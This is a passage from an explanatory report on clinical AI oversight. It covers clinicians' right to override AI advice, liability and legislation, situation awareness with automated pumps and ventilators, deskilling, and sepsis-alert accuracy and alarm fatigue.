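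Other answers in the same poll suggest why nurses might hesitate. 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 51% said that data from AI systems was used in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said that managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. A third had become less willing to report near misses, which would deprive hospitals of information they need to find an AI's errors.

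Hospitals can reasonably ask clinicians why they overrode an AI's recommendation, because the reasons help distinguish good overrides from bad ones. But if overriding requires writing a paragraph when accepting takes one click, a tired nurse will tend to accept. Hospitals could keep the override explanation very short and also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

Clinicians may also have little support when the AI is wrong. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, in which the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty.

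Legal liability can discourage clinicians from overriding an AI even when they are probably right. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's advice has a 60% chance of being wrong, and that either mistake would harm the patient equally. Overriding is then better for the patient. But if the override proved wrong, a lawyer could show a court that the doctor had dismissed a correct answer from the software, so the doctor might expect a wrong override to carry twice the personal penalty of a wrong acceptance. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting. A doctor who mainly wanted to stay out of court would accept the advice unless they were more than 67% sure it was wrong.

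Three of the 20 people in Cooper and colleagues' study raised the legal risk of not following an AI. Two others thought an AI tool could protect clinicians by documenting the reasons for a decision. That protection might also encourage clinicians to follow the tool, because the record would help them most when they had done what it recommended.

How the clinician worked also affects blame. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had worked with AI. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, against 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 to 33 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment compared one reading with two, so it doesn't show that overriding AI itself increases the risk of being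 blamed. It does suggest that a second reading protects the radiologist, though this takes up time that the AI was supposed to save. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, so the percentages may be different in court.

### Alerts that block an order

Some software deliberately makes alerts slow to override. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert for doctors who tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that increases the risk of bleeding. Doctors could not simply dismiss the alert like an ordinary pop-up and had to phone the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The alert did not use AI, but an AI tool could block orders in the same way.

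The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the blocking alert or to usual practice. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 blocking alerts (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 cases under usual practice (13.5%). But the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months, because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. None of them was harmed, according to Penn Medicine.

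The blocking alert led clinicians to drop the drug about 85 more times than usual practice did. This is hard to weigh against four delays because the main result was whether clinicians complied, not whether fewer patients bled. Some of the 85 dropped prescriptions may have been right for the patient.

The trial shows that a right to override is much less useful when using it takes time. Doctors could override the alert with a phone call, but the delay mattered most for patients who needed the drug urgently. A better design might let doctors go ahead at once with orders they mark as urgent, with a pharmacist reviewing each order straight afterwards.

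Prescribing alerts are still worth keeping. Nearly all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing. Results for patients were also generally good, with one exception being a rise in surgical infections after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Making every alert easy to dismiss is also risky. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn that doctors who face too many alerts may override the important ones along with the rest. Blocking an order makes most sense when the software is very reliable, going ahead could be catastrophic, and a short delay is harmless.

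### When clinicians are wrong to refuse

The main objection to protecting overrides is that clinicians also use them to reject correct AI advice. This objection is worth taking seriously, given the earlier finding that human checkers made results worse where AI outperformed people.

Whether overriding does more good than harm depends on how often clinicians are right to do it and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of overrides that reject wrong advice, *B* the average benefit of those overrides, and *C* the average harm from rejecting correct advice. Overriding helps patients on balance when:

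*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a right override does as much good as a wrong one does harm, overriding is worthwhile only when more than half of overrides are right. The threshold can be lower when a nurse pauses an insulin pump that seems to be giving too much. A wrong pause might cause an hour of slightly high blood sugar, while a right one might prevent severe hypoglycaemia. If the benefit is four times the harm, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than one in five pauses is right. The threshold can be much higher for dismissing a sepsis flag, because following a false flag may lead only to an unnecessary blood test, while dismissing a true one may lead to the patient's death. If the harm is nine times the benefit, more than 90% of dismissals would have to be right.

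Hospitals should therefore make some overrides easier than others. A nurse should be able to stop an infusion immediately, but dismissing a sepsis flag might reasonably require examining the patient first. On this view, Hart's refusal of the fluids was much easier to justify than ignoring the flag would have been.

The objection is also weaker where the clinician knows something that the AI doesn't. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A nurse in the Derby interviews described knowing from a look at a patient that the day would end badly. Such impressions can be wrong, so a hospital could ask clinicians who override the AI to state which fact it missed, and later check whether these overrides turned out better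 than those without such a reason.

Some discretion may lead people to accept more good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran experiments in which people chose between making forecasts themselves and using an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The participants weren't clinicians, so hospitals should test the idea before relying on it. For example, an insulin tool might let a nurse change the recommended rate by up to one unit an hour without asking anyone. That limit would keep a mistaken change from doing much harm, but the nurse would still need a way to stop the pump if the recommended rate were badly wrong.

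If a hospital's records show that most overrides of a particular tool leave patients worse off, even after staff have had training and feedback, the hospital should narrow their discretion to override it, perhaps by requiring a second clinician to agree. The hospital should also take on more responsibility for what the tool does. Keeping an override that staff should almost never use, mainly so that a clinician can be blamed, would protect the hospital by putting the clinician at risk.

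### Laws and union contracts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally applied these rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so manufacturers may not have to comply until August 2028.

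Article 14 deals with whether a clinician can override an AI, but not with what an employer may do to them afterwards. A 2026 California bill, AB 2575, tried to cover both. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, it would have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff that they may override an AI when their judgement and the standard of care require it. It would also have banned retaliation against workers solely for overriding, according to Capitol Weekly. The bill would have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden their system, which addresses the problem of clinicians being blamed for software they don't control.

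Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 in September 2026 but commended its goals (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026). He signed a different bill, AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps from January 2027 to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgement when AI informs care. They also may not use AI to perform clinical functions on its own if those functions legally require a licence (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). The Derby pump might well break that rule, because it chooses a protocol and starts the infusion itself. But Sheppard's account of the law mentions no specific ban on retaliation for an override, so a nurse in Hart's position might have to argue that a reprimand interfered with professional judgement.

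Industry has objected to such laws mainly because they are too broad. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed a California bill backed by the nurses' union, arguing that its definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used. The concern is reasonable, since a definition that covered every dose calculator would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

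A national bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), would go further than AB 1979. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output. Employers would have to allow timely overrides and train staff in when and how to make them, and could not punish staff for overrides that follow the rules. The bill would also ban sharing override data about identifiable clinicians, which addresses the nurses' worry about surveillance but might make it harder to find a clinician whose overrides regularly harm patients. The ban has an exception for malpractice cases, so a doctor's record of overrides could still reach a court. As of August 2026, LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), listed no action since the bill was referred to a committee in October 2025.

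Some nurses have negotiated protections through their unions instead. More than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals ended a strike in February 2026 with a three-year contract that limits the use of AI, according to HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract later that year, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports. At the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, an agreement with a group of unions gives workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. A say in which tools a hospital buys could prevent some bad alerts from reaching the ward, but protecting a nurse who refuses to follow an alert would also require a contract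 clause on discipline.

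## Awareness of what an automated system is doing

The right to stop an insulin pump protects a patient only if the nurse notices that the pump needs stopping, which takes situation awareness. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, argued that attention and working memory (the small amount of information people can keep in mind at once) are critical limits on this awareness. Both limits matter in intensive care, where a patient can be on 6 to 12 infusions at the same time.

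### Awareness of the patient and of the pump

Endsley's three levels of awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) apply separately to the patient and to the machine. Suppose that at noon a patient on an automatic insulin pump received a steroid, which raises blood sugar, and it is now two o'clock.

| Level | The patient | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Blood sugar has risen from 9 to 14 mmol/L | The insulin rate has risen from 2 to 5 units an hour |
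| Comprehension | The steroid is raising the blood sugar | The pump is responding to the sugar readings and has no record of the steroid |
| Projection | Blood sugar will probably stay high for the next hour | The pump will soon reach its upper limit of 6 units an hour |

A nurse can know one column well and the other badly. A nurse who knows about the steroid but hasn't looked at the pump will expect the high readings, but won't expect the pump to reach its limit. If the nurse has watched the pump but doesn't know about the steroid, they may suspect a loose line and waste time checking it. Projection is probably the most useful level, because it gives the nurse time to call a doctor before the pump reaches its limit.

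The same levels apply in other specialties. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the British professional body CIEHF, gives the example of an anaesthetist, who has to notice a sudden change in vital signs, work out its cause and anticipate how the patient will respond to a drug.

Usually no one person or device has all the relevant information. CIEHF describes distributed situation awareness, in which nurses, doctors and equipment each hold part of it and pass it on through conversation, displays and alarms. Each can hold different information, as long as it is compatible with what the others hold.

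Sujan and colleagues learned that intensive-care nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has prescribed it, then get the prescription afterwards. This breaks the protocol but helps the unit run smoothly. If the drug is a steroid, the nurse who gave it can allow for it when setting the insulin rate on an ordinary pump, but an autonomous pump can adjust for it only if somebody has recorded it. The insulin dose could therefore be wrong even if everyone at the bedside knew about the steroid and the pump was working correctly.

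### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion means being wrong about which rules a machine is following. It could happen with the Swiss insulin pump that could drop back to a flat rate. It could also happen with a pump imagined by Sujan and colleagues, which doses by a sliding scale, a table that gives an insulin rate for each range of blood sugar. At one point the pump calculates a 70% probability that the patient needs a different scale and a 30% probability that the current one is right. It switches scales by itself and displays an "uncertainty marker" to alert the clinician.

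Suppose the old scale gave 3 units an hour at a reading of 12 mmol/L and the new one gives 5. A nurse who missed the marker may later see the pump giving 5 units an hour at the same reading that produced 3 that morning. This is an automation surprise, in which a machine working as designed does something its user didn't expect. The nurse might reasonably conclude that the pump is faulty and stop it. A nurse who never compares the two rates is just as unaware of the switch but isn't surprised, which is more dangerous if the switch was a mistake. If the 70% figure is accurate, about three in ten such switches would be mistakes.

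A machine can also hide a growing problem by correcting for it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. This would have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot kept compensating until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

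An automatic ventilator could hide a problem in the same way. If it raises the oxygen in the inhaled air from 40% to 80% as a patient's lungs get worse, the patient's blood oxygen may stay at 95%. A nurse who watches only the blood oxygen will think the patient is stable.

### What a nurse learns by adjusting a pump

Automation reduces awareness partly because adjusting something by hand makes a person look at it. An intensive-care nurse told Sujan and colleagues that checking the pumps is part of assessing the patient. The nurse checks them during other bedside tasks and uses the time to look at the patient and talk to them. The nurse said that automating the adjustments "would probably only free up seconds", and thought relatives might wonder what a nurse who never touched the pumps was doing.

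If the nurse is right, automating the rate changes would save little time and remove a routine reason to go to the bedside. Sujan and colleagues warn that other work might then pull staff away from the patient.

However, this is only one nurse's estimate, and it covers only changes to the rate. Automation might save much more time on checking the 70 or so pieces of information that a nurse reviews before starting an infusion. It might also produce better doses, which would be worthwhile even if it saved no time. A hospital could keep some of the benefit of manual adjustment by requiring regular bedside assessments that don't depend on the pump.

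### Whether automation or poor feedback is to blame

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with a job that it also makes them less able to do. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge gave several reasons why they would struggle:

- Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making people log the readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
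- Operators need time to learn the current state of the process. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which isn't possible in an emergency.
- Skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an unpractised one overshoots in both directions. With insulin, that would mean blood sugar swinging between too high and too low, and the nurse might not know whether the fault or the corrections were to blame.

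Emergencies tend to need more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the least practice. The resulting lack of skill can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automatic system learned the work by hand, while their successors will not have.

Norman agreed that these problems exist but blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. A captain who hands control of a plane to an autopilot or to the first officer has stopped flying in either case. But if the plane starts to pull to one side, the first officer will probably mention having to correct it more and more, while the autopilot will correct it silently.

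Norman also pointed to a crash on Cape Cod in 1979 that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer didn't realise, because this captain hardly ever answered him. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated while landing, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. People can therefore also lose track of what a human colleague is doing if the colleague stops communicating.

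Bainbridge and Norman would predict different results from an insulin pump with excellent feedback. Norman's view implies that nurses would stay aware of what the pump is doing if it reported on its work as a good colleague would. Bainbridge expected people to stop looking at any display of a system that rarely fails, and to control the process badly when they had to take over. An experiment could test both views by recording how quickly nurses notice a fault and how well they then manage blood sugar by hand. Better feedback might well help nurses notice faults faster without much improving their manual control.

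Norman's own evidence shows how hard it is to provide good feedback. On another flight, fuel was leaking from one wing, and the autopilot kept the plane level by turning the control wheel. The crew could have seen the wheel turning, but nobody noticed until after the second officer had questioned a fuel gauge reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, despite having read the accident report.

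Norman concluded that information must reach people's attention, as conversation in a cockpit does. In 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that could do this in general without irritating its users. Current language models could probably write suitable remarks, but someone would still have to decide when a remark was worth a nurse's attention.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously, and Norman similarly wanted an autopilot to report when it was compensating more than usual. An insulin pump designed this way would alert the nurse when the dose needed to hold blood sugar steady had doubled, even if every reading was normal.

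### How researchers measure awareness

In one common method, the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation and ask participants questions. They might stop an exercise with an insulin pump, cover the screens, and ask the nurse for the current rate, why it last changed and the likely blood sugar in an hour. These questions directly test all three of Endsley's levels. The method takes a lot of preparation, though, and the questions may teach participants what to watch for in the next round.

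Eye tracking can be used on a real ward without interrupting anyone, but a nurse can look straight at a number without taking it in. Measuring how long people take to detect a fault is more relevant to safety. In the United Airlines study, crews took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise that the captain was incapacitated and correct the situation. But such a test covers only the fault the researchers chose, and they can't safely plant serious faults in equipment that is treating a patient.

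Researchers can also ask staff afterwards how aware they were. This is easy but unreliable, since a nurse who is wrong about the pump's mode doesn't know it and may rate their own awareness highly.

### Evidence from automatic ventilators

Closed-loop ventilators measure the patient's response and adjust their own settings. Studies of them mostly report how well the machine controls breathing, how much work it saves and how patients do. The systematic review *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* covered six commercial systems for critically ill patients. It found that several reduced manual changes, and that one also reduced alarms and the time staff spent at the ventilator. Few studies reported harm to patients, and the review found the research on staff workload insufficient.

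Less time at the ventilator helps a busy nurse, but it could also take away the regular contact the Derby nurse described. To show whether this happens, the studies would need to measure what staff knew about the patient and the machine.

*Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* cites a review of 51 randomised trials in which automated ventilation adjusted settings about as well as expert clinicians and reduced their workload. The benefit to patients is less certain. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* describes an analysis of 21 trials with 1,676 patients, in which automated systems shortened the time patients spent on a ventilator but had no strong effect on deaths.

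*Closed-Loop Versus Conventional Mechanical Ventilation in COVID-19 ARDS*, a study of patients with severe lung failure, suggests that automation lets inexperienced staff protect patients' lungs without exhaustive training. That is an advantage in a pandemic, when experienced staff may be unavailable. But this situation also worried Bainbridge, because inexperienced staff would be the least able to take over if the machine failed.

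*Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (Buehler, Herling and colleagues, 2021) studied attention more directly. In Zurich, 28 intensive-care nurses wore eye-tracking glasses while each looked after one patient on a closed-loop ventilator for about an hour. They looked at the ventilator for 13% of the time, mostly at the conventional settings and numerical readings, and much less at the two panels for the automatic control of oxygen and breathing. Nurses with more than a year's experience of the system looked at the oxygen panel for longer than the others.

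Buehler and colleagues think that nurses have not yet adapted to supervising the ventilator and need more training. But the nurses may have had good reasons to look at the numerical readings, which include the pressure and volume of each breath and help a nurse judge whether ventilation is gentle on the lungs. Their lack of attention to the oxygen panel is more worrying. That panel includes the percentage of oxygen in the inhaled air, and a nurse who rarely looked at it could miss that the ventilator was compensating for failing lungs.

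The study can't show whether automation changed what the nurses looked at, because it had no comparison with a manual mode. It also excluded glances at the patient, so the nurses may have been watching the patient instead. No emergency occurred during the recordings, so the study couldn't measure how quickly the nurses would notice one.

The nurses' questionnaires also show a gap between trust and reliance. Both groups gave the maximum score of 7 for intending to keep using the system, but only about 3 for its safety. Experienced nurses were less afraid of making mistakes with it, but they didn't rate it any safer.

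For insulin and anaesthesia too, patients can do well even when staff are poorly aware of what the system is doing. The Swiss patients could have had the same good blood sugar levels whether or not the nurses knew which mode the pump was in. A system that controls an anaesthetic could keep a patient at a steady depth of sleep while the dose slowly rose, and the anaesthetist might not notice. Anaesthesia would be a good setting for studying this, because researchers could pause a simulated operation, ask the anaesthetist about the dose, and then introduce a fault.

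### Loss of skill

The best-known clinical evidence on whether AI erodes the skills staff need to take over from it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In this Polish study, the share of patients in whom endoscopists found precancerous growths without AI help fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI was introduced.

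The four centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the researchers could also study unaided work. They compared 795 colonoscopies from before the centres introduced the AI with 648 that doctors performed afterwards on days when it was off. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower in the later period (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

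However, the centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

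The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found growths in 25.3% of 734 patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. AI usually increases detection, so something may have lowered it both with and without the AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths, the doctors may have been more rushed, or they may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced.

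If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost an ability. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less focused and less motivated without it. The clinical importance of the fall is also uncertain. Doctors found about as many advanced growths per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), although the study was too small to rule out a large change.

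Later evidence is mixed. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI kept improving. This suggests lasting loss of skill isn't inevitable. But the letter also notes that doctors found large growths and invasive cancers more often in the group examined without AI, with cancer found at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

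If that explanation is right, AI can reduce awareness even while it is switched on and working. The two groups of patients were well matched, and the study found differences too large to be easily explained by chance. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have been at higher risk in ways the matching missed.

Avoiding AI to preserve skill would also have drawbacks. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which access to AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. The study compared centres with and without AI, so it doesn't show how using AI affects doctors' unaided skill.

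Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. An intensive care unit could have nurses regularly manage simulated insulin infusions by hand. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI in nearly half of their later colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall in detection, manual work alone wasn't enough to prevent it, so staff may also need feedback on how well they perform without AI.

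### Whether a reliable system needs watching

Staff have reason to watch even a pump that almost never fails, because very rare faults can still matter to a hospital. Norman accepted that a machine that never failed and could handle every situation would need neither feedback nor an operator, but real machines fall short of that.

The Derby unit has 16 beds and about 100 nurses. Suppose that ten of its patients are on automatic pumps at any time, and that a pump has a serious fault once in every 1,000 patient-days. The unit would then need someone to deal with a serious fault three or four times a year, but each nurse would face one only about every 27 years. Most nurses would reasonably come to think they could safely ignore the pump.

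Nurses can't watch the pumps closely for long, so equipment should do the continuous monitoring and alert staff when something changes, but not so often that they stop responding. Nurses would still need enough awareness to understand an alert and act on it. They would also need to catch cases where the pump is working correctly but lacks information, such as an unrecorded steroid. A reliability figure based only on equipment faults would omit those cases.

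How much staff need to know in advance depends partly on what happens when the machine stops. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Many patients could safely go without insulin for a few minutes while a nurse worked out what had happened. A patient who can't breathe without a ventilator can't wait that long, so the nurse needs to know beforehand how much support the machine has been giving.

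## Alerts: when an AI should interrupt

An alert about a patient usually starts as a risk score. The hospital or the manufacturer chooses how high that score must be before the software interrupts someone. Any threshold will produce some false alerts and miss some patients.

### The arithmetic of false alerts

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the system raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which matters most to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

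Here is a constructed example with 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have sepsis, at two possible thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 64% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 400 | 320 |
| False alerts | 950 | 285 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 53% |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 100 | 180 |

At a specificity of 90%, the AI would falsely flag 950 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, which is more than the total number of patients who have it. The share of alerts that are false rises as the condition gets rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had sepsis, the low threshold would give 80 true alerts and 990 false ones, so about 7% would be right. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.2%.

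The low threshold finds 80 more patients than the high one and adds 665 false alerts, or about eight for each extra patient. If checking a patient takes ten minutes, those false alerts take less than an hour and a half of staff time per extra case of a disease that often kills. On these numbers, the low threshold looks clearly better.

That conclusion assumes that staff respond equally well at both thresholds. Suppose instead that they act on 90% of alerts at the high threshold, where half are right, but only 60% at the low one, where most are wrong. They would then act on 288 true alerts rather than 240 by using the high threshold, so the less sensitive system would help more patients. In this example, that remains true whenever the response rate at the low threshold is less than four-fifths of the rate at the high one. A hospital therefore needs to know how its staff respond to choose a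 threshold well.

### Alarm fatigue and reasoned dismissal

False alarms make people slower to respond to alerts, and misses make them less willing to assume that all is well when there is no alert. In the example, 5% of all patients have sepsis, but among those without an alert only 1.2% do at the low threshold and 1.9% at the high one, so the absence of an alert is quite informative. A nurse who reacted to one missed case by rechecking every patient would lose much of the system's benefit. Staff see false alarms all day but may learn of a miss hours later or never, so a hospital that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will probably set it too high.

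Alarm fatigue occurs when staff respond to alerts more slowly or less often because they have been exposed to many, most of them false or unimportant. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if someone is expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet that definition.

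Dismissing an alert isn't in itself a sign of fatigue. Suppose two nurses each get 100 alerts, 20 of them true, and each dismisses 70. One examines the patients and dismisses 70 false alerts. The other dismisses 70 without reading them, 56 false and 14 true. Both have an override rate of 70%, but only the second nurse has put patients at risk by missing true alerts.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments had one every 30 seconds on average, or 17 to 18 an hour for each nurse. About 85% were technical alarms, which report a presumed sensor fault such as a loose electrode. (Intensive care may be noisier still, though estimates vary widely. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* cites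 100 to 400 alarms per bed per day, and *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 per patient.)

Staff in the Swedish departments typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. For every 100 additional alarms an hour, the typical response slowed by less than a second for severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for less severe ones. This looks more like staff setting priorities under pressure than becoming less responsive to alarms in general, although one nurse in an interview compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true, and the hours with the most alarms were probably also the busiest, so workload could explain some of the delay.

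### How often sepsis alerts are right

By August 2025, 731 hospitals had the second version of Epic's sepsis model, though more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the inaccurate first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. The new version is considerably better, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis.

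Those figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the score can cross the threshold many times for the same person. If each score is counted separately, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran silently and without local training. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. The ratio a nurse sees is probably somewhere in between, depending on how many repeat alerts the hospital suppresses.

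FDA (2026) based its clearance of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) on more recent data from 7,732 hospital visits, 233 of them with sepsis. The system flagged 79.4% of the sepsis cases and left 89.5% of the other patients unflagged, almost exactly the same rates as at the low threshold in the constructed example. Because only 3% of patients had sepsis, only about 19% of flagged patients had it, and 11.7% of individual flags were correct. The sensitivity fell short of the target set before the study, but FDA cleared the system on its overall performance.

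| System and setting | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis | Individual alerts or scores that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, four hospitals (FDA) | 79% | 19% | 12% |
| Epic version 2, four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 60% | 13–26% | 3–5% |
| Epic version 2, Boston area (Tuttle and colleagues) | 62% | 14.5% | 4% |

We can't tell from this table which product is better, because the studies measured accuracy differently. For TREWS, a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, even if it came after onset, when a doctor might already have started treatment. The Epic studies counted only scores before onset as correct, and used shorter windows for individual scores (8 or 12 hours).

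Whether a sepsis alert is correct can also depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits under the definition researchers mostly use, and in 1.2% under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting.

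A more serious problem with the Epic figures is that Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient and staff wrongly ignored the alert, the study would count it as false. An alert that prompted unnecessary antibiotics could count as true. Positive predictive value measured this way partly reflects whether staff believed the alert, so it can't reliably show how much harm alarm fatigue does.

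Hospitals' own announcements are harder to interpret. Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported that TREWS, which Bayesian Health sells, gave ten times fewer false alerts than older tools at one of its hospitals and identified 46% more cases. The clinic gave no absolute numbers, so the share of alerts that were correct is unknown. It has also invested in Bayesian Health.

### How staff respond, and whether patients do better

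Staff can respond well to sepsis alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that in 2022 research on TREWS, a sepsis-detection AI, clinicians evaluated almost 90% of the alerts, more than half of them within an hour. The researchers said that other systems typically had 6% to 45% of their alerts evaluated. Karin Molander, an emergency doctor, told Scientific American that some sepsis warnings are false so often that staff switch them off without acknowledging them.

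*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a system called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. Nurses closed only 5.9% of its alerts without choosing a reply, and in about 55% of cases they replied that they would tell a doctor immediately, even though only about one alert in five was expected to be right at the threshold used. One likely reason is that the alerts were rare, at 1.65 per nurse per month. Nurses in the larger Swedish departments had ten times that many monitor alarms in an hour. Choosing "will notify" takes one click, however, so the replies don't show whether nurses actually told a doctor.

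The best-known claim that these alerts save lives is that TREWS reduced deaths by 18.7% in relative terms. That figure compares flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with flagged patients whose alert wasn't confirmed that quickly. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rated the study at serious risk of bias, because whether a clinician responds promptly isn't random. Prompt responses may be more common on well-staffed shifts, which would exaggerate the benefit, or for patients who look very ill, which would hide some of it. Even without this bias, the comparison would estimate the benefit of responding promptly to an alert, not the benefit of installing the system.

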